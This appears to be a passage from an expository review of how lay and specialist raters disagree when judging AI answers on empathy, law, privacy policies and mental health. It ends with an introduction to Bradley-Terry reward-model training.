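In the studies of medical and dietary answers, part of the disagreement could always have come from raters not knowing a relevant fact. Ratings of empathy mostly avoid this problem because everything a rater has to judge is in the conversation. Kumar and colleagues compared three communication experts with crowdworkers and with language models on 21 questions about supportive replies. The table gives a selection of the results as weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on the scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. The model in the table is Google's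 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the question asked about the reply | Experts with one another | Experts with crowdworkers | Experts with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expressed warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

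Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed among themselves, with a correlation of 0.67. For the crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17. They often disagreed with the experts even on questions that the experts found clear, so vague questions don't explain their low agreement.

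The crowdworkers also rated more generously than the experts, with higher averages on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter says, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's emotions, because it treats her trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated her emotions, a third thought it encouraged her to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In the set this conversation comes from, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the cases that the experts considered dismissive, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

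These raters had read the same sentence and none was missing a specialised fact about it, so they must have applied "dismissing" differently, held different standards, or read with different amounts of care. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave the supporter credit for meaning well, while the experts kept to definitions from communication theory. They add that the crowdworkers may simply have made less effort. An hour's training didn't remove the difference. The trained crowdworkers' agreement with the experts on whether a reply explored the person's feelings was 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts. On warmth and concern, however, they agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another.

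Experts may not be the right standard for all of these questions. "Would this make the person feel understood?" is about the person who asked for support, and some of those people had rated the replies themselves. On six questions with such ratings, the crowdworkers agreed with the support seekers more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that both crowdworkers and support seekers may have given high scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings look more alike than their actual opinions were. Even 0.33 is low, and a company that wants to know whether a reply made someone feel understood would do better to ask that person than to hire either group.

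## Lay and legal readings of legal terms and legal AI answers

A lay rater who reads a medical term differently from a physician has usually misread it. Whether the same is true of a legal term depends on the term. Some legal terms are technical, as medical terms are, and others are everyday words that legislators have given definitions few readers would guess. But judges leave some words for ordinary people to interpret, and for those the lay reading may be correct.

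### Who decides what a legal word means

The word "sell" can have a legal definition even though, unlike "consideration", it doesn't look like a technical term. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, lets Californians tell a business not to sell their personal information. *Fighting the Fog* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Act's definition, which covers renting, disclosing or otherwise passing on the information "for monetary or other valuable consideration". Under this definition, a website that gives an advertising firm its visitors' browsing histories in return for free software has arguably sold those histories. If an AI answer said that the site sells its visitors' data, a lay rater might mark the answer as false because no money changed hands.

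Businesses have trouble with the definition too. Chen and colleagues read the privacy policies of 95 of the most popular websites in the United States. Many companies said they did not sell personal information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that they might be selling it as the Act defines the term. A lay rater who disagrees with one company about what "sell" means may therefore agree with another.

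Chen and colleagues then showed 364 Californians excerpts from such policies and asked how likely the companies were to use data in various ways. This was difficult partly because companies used the terms inconsistently, and partly because participants didn't know how the Act defines words such as "sale" and "service provider". In the Act, a service provider is a company that processes information for a business under a contract that forbids it to use the information for anything else, whereas most people probably think of their phone or internet company.

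For other words, ordinary usage is the standard. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, cites the US Supreme Court's principle that a criminal law should warn people "in language that the common world will understand". The Court stated it in 1931, when it reversed a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane under a statute on stolen motor vehicles, because in everyday speech a vehicle is something that moves on land.

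Judges sometimes let the jury decide what a word means. At Bill Cosby's 2018 retrial for sexual assault, the jurors asked for the legal definition of consent. The judge told them that they already had the definition of the crime, and that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". Predicting that jury's verdict therefore required knowing how lay people understand "consent", and lay people are a better source for that than lawyers.

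A lay rater usually can't tell whether a word in a legal answer has its ordinary meaning or a technical one. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse found that lay readers regularly assume a technical meaning. That assumption would help a rater with "consideration", but with "vehicle" it could lead the rater to doubt an ordinary reading that the Supreme Court shared.

### Consent obtained by a lie

In most areas of American law, judges hold that consent obtained by fraud does not count as consent. A surgeon who lies to get a patient's agreement may have committed battery, and a buyer can cancel a contract if the seller lied about something important. But Sommers counts only seven states in which fraud always invalidates consent to sex, and judges disagree about whether consent to a search is valid if the police lied to get in. Most philosophers who write about consent think that a person must give it knowingly,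 as well as freely and competently.

Sommers tested whether lay people agree. She gave American adults short stories in which someone makes clear that they would refuse a proposal under a certain condition. The other person knows this and lies about the condition, and the first person says yes. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who is married, tells her he isn't. Participants rated whether Ellen had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The table gives the average ratings for this story and five others.

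| Story | Participants | Consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A man lies about being married | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon lies that insurance will cover an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police lie about what they are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller lies about termites in a house | 48 | 73 |
| A man lies about having HIV and passes it on | 52 | 49 |

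The participants disapproved of the lies. They rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100, but only 12% rated Ellen's consent below 50, and 32% rated it 100. Even in the HIV story, which Sommers included as an extreme case, about half thought the woman had consented. Sommers also gave the other five stories to a national sample of 252 people and found no significant difference between the stories, so attitudes to sex can't be the whole explanation.

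The house sale is the weakest example of a conflict with the law. A contract obtained by fraud is voidable, meaning it stands until the deceived buyer cancels it, so a participant who thinks the buyers entered into a real contract is close to a lawyer's view. The surgery story is a better example, since a lawyer would say the patient never gave valid consent to the operation.

Participants may have taken "consent" in a different sense from lawyers. The legal theorist Peter Westen, whom Sommers discusses, distinguishes factual consent, which is only agreeing to something, from legal consent, which makes the act permissible. In 1992 a Texas grand jury declined to indict a man who had attacked a woman at knifepoint. Several jurors apparently thought she had consented because she agreed to submit if he wore a condom. Westen suggests they took "consent" in the factual sense when the judge meant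 the legal one. Sommers's participants could have done the same, because Ellen said yes.

To test this, Sommers gave 111 people one of two further stories. In one, a man gets a woman to sleep with him by lying about being married. In the other, he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret of hers unless she does. The woman agrees in both, and a separate group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. If most people used "consent" to mean saying yes, they would have given both women a high rating. They seem to agree with lawyers that threats invalidate consent, but not that lies do.

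In another experiment, 101 people judged a case in which a patient was already going to have ankle surgery. Her surgeon offered to fix a bunion during the same operation, and she wanted this only if her insurance would pay. In one version, he truthfully told her it wouldn't, she said no, and he fixed the bunion anyway. In the other, he lied that it would, and she said yes. The average consent rating was 8 in the first version and 42 in the second. People also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes (5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2). So they tended to think an act was less wrong when they rated it as more consensual.

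But 42 is below the middle of the scale, whereas ratings of the ankle patient's consent averaged 67 after the same lie about insurance. Sommers also asked participants to vote as jurors, and told them that battery means intentionally touching someone without their authorisation. Of these participants, 60% said the surgeon who lied had committed battery, which is also the lawyers' answer. So the gap between lay and legal judgements depends a good deal on the details of the case and on the question asked.

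Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, conclude that when judging consent, lay people care whether a person has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but not whether she used it in that case. A deceived patient has that capacity, even though the lie kept her from making an informed choice. Lay people still think some lies defeat consent. According to *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), one proposed explanation is that a lie about the core of an act defeats consent, while a lie about a side issue does not. Judges have long drawn a similar line between fraud about what the act is and fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. Many legal scholars criticise this doctrine, so lay people may be closer to judges than to scholars on this point.

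The stories told participants about the lies, so they knew the facts of the cases. But most of them may not have known the legal rule that fraud defeats consent. If they learned it, they would presumably change their minds about what a judge would decide, but they might still think the patient had consented. An AI answer that tells the patient "you did not consent to this operation" is legally correct, yet a lay rater could mark it wrong. If the model wrote instead that a court would probably not treat her agreement as valid, the rater would have less reason to object.

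Sommers compared lay people's ratings with legal rules and published philosophy, and did not give the stories to lawyers. She thinks many consent theorists would rate Ellen's consent at 0. Practising lawyers might give a wider range of ratings, particularly if the question doesn't specify the legal sense of "consent".

### The same privacy policies, three groups of readers

Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues (2015), in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, asked specialists and lay people the same questions about the privacy policies of online shops and of news and entertainment companies. The nine basic questions they wrote covered how the companies collected, used and kept personal data. The respondents were law and public policy graduate students at three American universities, privacy experts, and crowdworkers who represented typical internet users.

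Experts, students and crowdworkers understood certain practices for collecting and deleting data in the same way. They differed most over data sharing, where the experts disagreed with both other groups and people within the same group disagreed with one another.

Law students know far more law than the average crowdworker, but the students' readings still didn't match the experts'. Physicians outside gastroenterology had a similar problem with "regurgitation". So a company hiring specialists to label answers about data sharing probably needs people who work on privacy.

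Some of the disagreement probably comes from the policies themselves, since a passage that experts can't agree about may well support more than one reading. Chen and colleagues later found that companies were often vague about who received the data they shared. A lay rater who disagrees with one expert about a passage that experts dispute hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Where all the groups agree, lay people can presumably do some of the experts' work, and researchers have since used crowdworkers to label the data practices in privacy policies.

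Experts and non-experts also differ in how they interpret what a privacy policy leaves out. Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Privacy*, describe a finding by Reidenberg's group that when a policy didn't mention a practice, non-experts often thought it was unclear whether the company could do it. Experts more often concluded, correctly, that the company could.

This difference could easily affect how an AI answer is rated. A user might ask an assistant whether a shop can share her purchase history when the shop's policy doesn't mention sharing it. If the assistant says yes because the policy doesn't forbid it, an expert would probably mark the answer as correct. A lay rater who checked the policy might mark it as unsupported, even if she understood every word. Explaining the policy's vocabulary wouldn't change her label, but telling her the legal rule the expert applied might.

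A lay misreading can also have legal consequences. Reidenberg and colleagues argue that if privacy policies mislead the general public, regulators could treat them as unfair and deceptive. Tang and colleagues point out that European law requires companies to explain their use of data in "clear and plain language". A privacy lawyer is the right person to judge an AI answer about what a policy permits, but would need to know how customers read the policy before judging an answer about whether it is clear enough for them.

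### Misread terms and their effect on ratings

Many people misunderstand even the phrase "privacy policy". A company's privacy policy can say that it shares users' data. But in 2003 the communication scholar Joseph Turow found that 57% of home internet users thought a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites or companies. Pew Research Center reported about a decade later that little had changed. Turow thinks this is because many people look only at the label and take it to mean that the company protects their privacy.

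Tang and colleagues tested 22 terms that companies use in these policies. They began with 57 terms and asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to define them in their own words. They picked 20 terms that people seemed to misunderstand and two that most people understood, based on the 80 usable responses. They then asked a larger group multiple-choice questions about most of the terms, with an example sentence for each, and analysed 800 responses.

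Fewer than 60% of people could correctly define any of the 20 difficult terms, and for nine of them the figure was below 30%. Some mistakes were common:

- 28% thought that "device fingerprinting" meant using a fingerprint as a password. It actually means recognising a device by its combination of settings and other features.
- 23% thought that a "pixel tag" was a way to identify an image. It is a tiny, usually invisible image that lets a company know when someone has opened a page or an email.
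- 21% thought that a company could read their messages if its app used "end-to-end encryption", which is designed to prevent exactly that.

These figures don't show how well people understand privacy policies in general, because Tang and colleagues chose difficult terms. They also based the wrong answer options on mistakes participants made in the first study, which would have made those options tempting. Most of the terms come from computing, so the right specialist for "pixel tag" is an engineer. A lawyer who had never worked with software might get several of the terms wrong.

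Tang and colleagues used the second part of their survey to test whether technical terms change people's ratings, which the medical vocabulary studies did not test. They described the same data practice once with the technical term and once in plain language, and asked people how comfortable they were with each version. The wording made a significant difference for 60% of the commonly misunderstood terms they considered.

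People were more comfortable with a company that collected "metadata" than with one that listed the kinds of metadata it would collect. But they were less comfortable with "browser storage" than with an explanation that the company would store the information on their own device. If lay raters judged whether an app's practices were safe, unexplained terms could make them too lenient about some and too strict about others. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't correct this.

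Misunderstanding may not be the only reason for these shifts. A list of kinds of metadata is more vivid than the word "metadata" and could make even someone who knows the definition uneasy. Tang and colleagues could have checked this by seeing whether the wording mattered less to people who had defined the term correctly. Comfort is also a vague measure, so they ran a smaller follow-up that asked 108 people how likely they were to accept each policy.

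### Confidence in advice from a lawyer or a model

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied lay reactions to legal advice from an AI model. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on a British online forum. Three British lawyers, each a specialist in one of these subjects, answered the questions briefly. OpenAI's 2024 model ChatGPT-4o also answered them.

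In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK each read nine answers by the lawyers and nine by the model. They rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

| Experiment | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
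|---|---|---|---|
| First, authors hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, authors named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, authors hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, people who didn't know who wrote the advice were more confident about the model's advice, but only by half a point in one and a quarter of a point in the other. Among people who did know, the difference was not significant. The averages were all around 7, so participants were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice.

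In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell lawyers' answers from a model's somewhat, but not reliably. They guessed on a six-point scale whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. Given one randomly chosen answer from each, a typical participant would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

These experiments measure preference and recognition, not understanding. Nobody asked participants what the legal terms meant or whether the advice was correct, and Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy. We therefore can't tell whether people who preferred the model's advice were making a mistake.

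The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words compared with 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while models' answers often sound confident. Lawyers rarely give advice in a single paragraph, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage. There were only three lawyers, one of them also an author of the study, so their personal styles could also have affected the ratings.

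The question about confidence may have favoured the model for another reason. Schneiders and colleagues print one full pair of answers for each of three areas of law. In all three pairs, the model's answer recommends getting professional help, but only one of the lawyers' answers does. A rater can easily feel confident about acting on advice to see a solicitor, whatever they think of the legal analysis before it.

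The same examples contain terms that a lay reader could misunderstand. In one question, a man's car got stuck on a speed bump and blocked the road. He ran away after an angry driver threatened him, and he later received a ticket. According to the model's answer, the threat could be relevant to his defence. The lawyer writes that the circumstances "may amount to mitigation", which means he would still be guilty but might pay a smaller fine. A reader who thinks mitigation is a kind of defence would miss the difference between the two answers.

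Understanding the words isn't always enough to choose between the answers. In the planning example, a council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. The model's answer is that the homeowner should comply and seek guidance on the alternatives. The lawyer says that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who follows the model's advice may give up a fence he was entitled to build.

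A lay rater might prefer the model's answer because she doesn't know the planning rules, or because she knows them but still thinks good advice should keep people out of trouble with the council. Lawyers' ratings of the same answers would at least show how often lay people prefer advice that a lawyer considers wrong. None of these legal studies collected such ratings, so they have no counterpart to the physicians' relabelling in *ClinAlign*.

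## How far specialists agree with one another

Lawyers' ratings of the advice about the speed bump and the fence would have been a good check on the lay ratings only if other lawyers would have rated the advice in much the same way. Putnam's division of labour works for gold partly because it hardly matters which jeweller tests the ring. If psychiatrists disagree about whether an answer is "safe", their use of the word gives little help to a lay rater who tries to follow it.

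Specialists can disagree about a case and still use the same word to mean the same thing. Two radiologists who read an X-ray differently still mean the same disease by "pneumonia", and further tests may show which of them is wrong. But two specialists who disagree about whether an answer is "appropriate" may already agree on all the facts, in which case further tests would not settle the disagreement.

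### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how closely psychiatrists agree about AI answers on mental health. They invented messages from users with problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to suicidal thoughts, and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message, a man mentions that he is drinking more, his hangovers last longer and his wife wants him to cut back. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 answers each.

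Three certified psychiatrists, A, B and C, scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The rubric described what each score meant. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, scoring practice answers and discussing their disagreements.

| Factor | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
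|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
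| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues count an intraclass correlation below 0.40 as poor, and every factor falls below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the correlation, but only to 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

These statistics make the psychiatrists' scores look further apart than they were. On average, a score was about half a point from the mean of the three. For comparison, the average distance would be 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. The mean scores for harm and correctness were close to the top of the scale. When most answers are about equally good, small differences between raters outweigh the differences between answers and lower the agreement statistics, much as kappa drops when only a few answers are unsafe. The low agreement figure for correctness therefore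 doesn't show that psychiatrists disagree about the facts of their field. The rubric also graded errors partly by the harm they could do, so correctness scores included a judgement about risk.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects. For answers that might support suicidal thoughts, the average distance from the mean was 0.598, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues say in their abstract that the suicide category produced the most disagreement, but in their table, answers that might reinforce hallucinations scored slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only about 0.14 points.

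The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries reflects a steady gap between the psychiatrists' scores. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Alpha counts such a gap as disagreement. If one rater gave every answer a 2 and another gave every answer a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had ranked any answer above another. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so A's score hardly helps to predict C's. A and C plainly disagreed about what an answer had to do to earn a 4, but the figures don't show that they disagreed about which answers were better.

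### Concept, standard or tolerance for risk

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings and concluded that the disagreement came from three coherent clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another.

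The clearest disagreement was about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The rubric may have contributed. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the model's role, and a 2 was for an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have judged such answers by the missing disclaimer, and A by the other two features.

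If so, A and C were partly using one word to answer two questions, and they might agree if someone asked separately whether the answer disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it overstepped. They would probably still disagree about whether an AI should make that disclosure every time. C's reason was that a model can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they can consult. This is a difference in standards, and Jafari and colleagues think both positions are defensible. If a company averaged A's 4 and C's 2, it would record a 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive, although neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way.

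The psychiatrists also differed in how sharply they distinguished the factors. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for B, who treated them almost as one quality, and 0.40 for A. It was 0.05 for C, but C gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries, which limits any correlation. The difference between A and B is better evidence than a low alpha that the psychiatrists' concepts differed, though B may have formed an overall impression of each answer and scored both factors from it.

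Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists had different tolerances for risk when rating answers on suicide and self-harm, but their data on harm don't clearly support this. On the rubric's scale for likelihood of harm, a 4 meant a 1 to 20% chance that the user would act on harmful content, and a 3 meant 21 to 50%. If the psychiatrists kept to these definitions, their very low agreement came from different estimates of that chance, not from different tolerances for risk. They may not have kept to them, though, since scores for likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.91.

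They had good reason to estimate the risk differently, because the messages revealed so little about their senders. "I might imagine a different person than you do," B said in the interview. Psychiatrists have trouble judging this kind of risk even with a real patient. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. So part of the disagreement may come from missing facts, as it often does with lay raters, but here the specialists lack those facts too. Giving all three the same description of the user would show how much of the disagreement comes from the missing facts.

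Jafari and colleagues also probably misinterpret C's scores for harm, which were the highest of the three. They say these scores show that C saw the most potential for harm, and they describe C as having the strictest outlook throughout. But in the published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed it, C considered the answers less harmful than the other two did, as well as less empathetic and weaker on boundaries. If they instead used 5 to mean severe harm, all three considered most of the answers very dangerous, which is hard to believe. C therefore probably had high standards for some criteria but not others, and wasn't stricter or less tolerant of risk in general.

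Jafari and colleagues present their result as showing that trained psychiatrists with a shared rubric can differ this much. Three raters are enough to show that, but not how common each outlook is in the profession. We can't even be sure that the outlooks explain the scores, because only one person represents each of them. The widest gap in average scores was between A and C, although both specialise in children and adolescents. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The psychiatrists also explained their reasons only after they had finished rating, and people may describe their judgements as more principled than they were.

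### Sixteen law professors

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about law in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then wrote short answers to ten questions that other professors had submitted, spending about three minutes on each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM had access to the professors' casebook.

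The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. For each pair, they had to choose the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. They preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. Salinas and colleagues also calculated how often two judges made the same choice, using pairs of one Gemini answer and one professor's answer that at least two judges had compared.

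| Type of question | Example | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Case or code | Why did the court treat one shop advertisement as an offer but not another? | 68% |
| Doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 65% |
| Hypothetical | Can someone withdraw a prize when the swimmers racing for it are halfway? | 65% |
| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? | 77% |

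Judges who all tend to prefer Gemini will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Salinas and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with a minimum based on p, the share of judges who preferred Gemini's answer in a given pair:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2p|

They describe this as the level of agreement to expect if the judges shared a liking for the model but otherwise followed their own tastes. The observed agreement was well above that level, so they conclude that the professors share a professional standard.

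The comparison can't support that conclusion. The minimum is always at or below the observed agreement, so no set of votes could have counted against a shared standard. Suppose 12 of 16 judges choose Gemini's answer. The minimum is 0.50. The judges form 120 pairs, of which 72 agree, so the observed agreement is 0.60, whatever the judges' reasons were. If two of three judges choose Gemini's answer, both figures are one third.

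A fairer comparison is with two judges who choose independently, each picking Gemini at its overall rate of 75.92%. They would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.7592² + 0.2408²). The professors' 65% agreement on doctrine and hypotheticals is barely above that, and their 68% on cases and code is only a little higher. Their 77% on policy is clearly more than independent choices would produce.

The professors agreed most about policy, even though policy questions often have no settled answer. They may have agreed that one answer gave fuller reasons without agreeing about the policy itself. On doctrine, two answers about counteroffers can both be correct, but the professors still had to choose one. In that case, they might choose based on style or emphasis, or at random, so all sixteen could understand "counteroffer" the same way and still show low agreement on doctrine.

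The other results are better evidence that the professors' preferences overlapped. The worst-rated professor's answers beat the models' in 3% of comparisons, and the best-rated professor's did so in 51%. If the judges had chosen only by personal taste, each professor would have won about a quarter of the time. Judges also tended to choose a colleague's answer over a model's more often when other judges had rated that colleague highly. One shared preference may have been for thorough answers, since longer ones won more often, but measures of length and style didn't fully account for the models' advantage.

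This is evidence that the professors share a sense of which answer is better for a student, a judgement that combines accuracy, clarity and usefulness. It doesn't show that they would agree on whether a single answer was good enough. When judging, they could mark any answer as harmful to learning. On average, 12% of the judges who saw a professor's answer did so, compared with under 4% for a model's. For one professor's answers, the figure was almost 40%. Salinas and colleagues don't report how often two judges marked the same answer.

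The contrast with the psychiatrists may therefore come largely from the method. A choice between two answers doesn't show how strict a rater is. If A and C had compared pairs of answers for their handling of boundaries, the wide gap between their scores wouldn't have mattered, and they might have made similar choices. The sixteen professors were also a rather uniform group. All of them taught from the same casebook, as did the other forty-four who were approached but didn't take part, and professors from the highest-ranked law schools were over-represented. Practising lawyers from different fields might well agree less.

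### Legal meaning and legal compliance

Two studies had people with legal training score texts one at a time, which is closer to what the psychiatrists did. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) asked whether a simplified sentence kept the legal meaning of the original. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle", for example, could make a sentence cover more than the original did, because in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

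Five law students made three judgements about each pair of texts, after a practice round with feedback.

| Judgement | Scale | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of clause it is, such as an exclusion | 18 types | 60% | 0.55 |
| Whether the new text is simpler | 4 levels | 57% | 0.18 |
| Whether it keeps the legal meaning | 1 to 10 | 26% | 0.10 |

The students agreed least about legal meaning, but the 26% exaggerates the difference from simplicity, because two people are less likely to choose the same number out of ten than the same level out of four. The alphas of 0.10 and 0.18 are much closer together. The students agreed much more on the type of clause. Their legal education had presumably taught them what an exclusion is, but it hadn't given them a common rule for how much detail a sentence can lose before its legal meaning changes.

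The scoring procedure probably made disagreements about legal meaning larger. The students first decided whether a text seemed accurate, imprecise or completely wrong. They then started from the highest score in that range (10 for accurate, 6 for imprecise) and took off a point for each error. Two students who found the same single error but chose different ranges could therefore give a 9 and a 5. Two of the five students chose the lowest range more often than the others. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that these two students' expertise may have led them to think of context and case law that the isolated sentences left out. Most of the students were also reluctant to say that any two legal sentences were equivalent, so the researchers changed the top of the scale to say that the meaning "tends to be preserved".

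In *AIReg-Bench* (2026), Marino, Hunter and colleagues found much higher agreement (alpha 0.651) on whether an AI system complied with the European Union's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional systems, such as one for scoring credit applications. Six people, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, attended a training session on the Act. For each extract, three of them rated the probability that the system complied with one article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

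Two of the six leaned in opposite directions, with one scoring 0.92 points below the group on average and the other 0.60 above. Alpha rises to 0.786 without them, but this doesn't show that they were wrong. Leaving out the people who differ most will raise agreement in any group, and these two were a third of the team. Marino and colleagues kept their ratings in the analysis to avoid excluding people after seeing the results.

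The extracts also help explain the high alpha. The researchers deliberately steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards violations, so the differences between extracts were large, whereas the psychiatrists had to compare answers that were mostly decent. Even so, one extract about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Marino and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the newness of the Act, which courts had not yet interpreted, so lawyers had no established meaning to follow. The annotators could mark ratings they found difficult but rarely did, so specialists may not notice which of their judgements a colleague would dispute.

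### Where there is a shared use to defer to

Specialists agree most about words for which their profession has a common test or definition. The Chinese digestive specialists agreed on "regurgitation", the Californian physicians largely agreed on what raises the risk of breast cancer, and the law students agreed on types of clause. The evidence is more indirect for doctrines such as the counteroffer. The professors who wrote the contract questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, but nobody checked whether all sixteen professors would have given the same answer.

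An official definition doesn't always make specialists agree. Jafari and colleagues report that when researchers tested how consistently clinicians applied diagnoses from DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A lay person who defers to psychiatrists about the least reliable of these diagnoses can still mean the same condition they do, but the label she gives would depend a good deal on which psychiatrist she asked.

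A better psychiatrist or a more thorough examination may not settle whether an answer is "safe" or "appropriate". When people disagree about an answer to a suicidal user, part of the disagreement is about what that user will do, which is a question of fact even if nobody can answer it in advance. The rest is about how much risk is acceptable and what an AI owes the people who talk to it. Psychiatrists don't appear to share a use of "appropriate" that settles those questions, so a lay rater who deferred to them would still not have an answer.

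The specialists presumably agree about extreme cases, but current models rarely produce them. The rubric gives the lowest score for severity to an answer that supplies a lethal dose, and it is hard to imagine A, B or C scoring it differently. A lay rater who calls that answer safe because they don't recognise the dose as lethal is wrong by any psychiatrist's standard. But if a lay rater marks an answer down for not mentioning that it came from an AI, they disagree only with some specialists, since A would not mark it down and C would.

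## What a model learns from lay ratings, and whether deference helps

When a lay rater calls a lethal dose safe, the mistake affects the assistant only through the reward model. Whether the reward model learns the mistake depends on how training turns labels into scores and how many other raters made the same one.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

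P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so a high score means only that an answer is likely to be preferred to the alternatives.

Engineers train the reward model on the raters' recorded choices. For each choice they calculate a loss:

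loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is small if the reward model scored the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, and large if it scored the rejected answer higher. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

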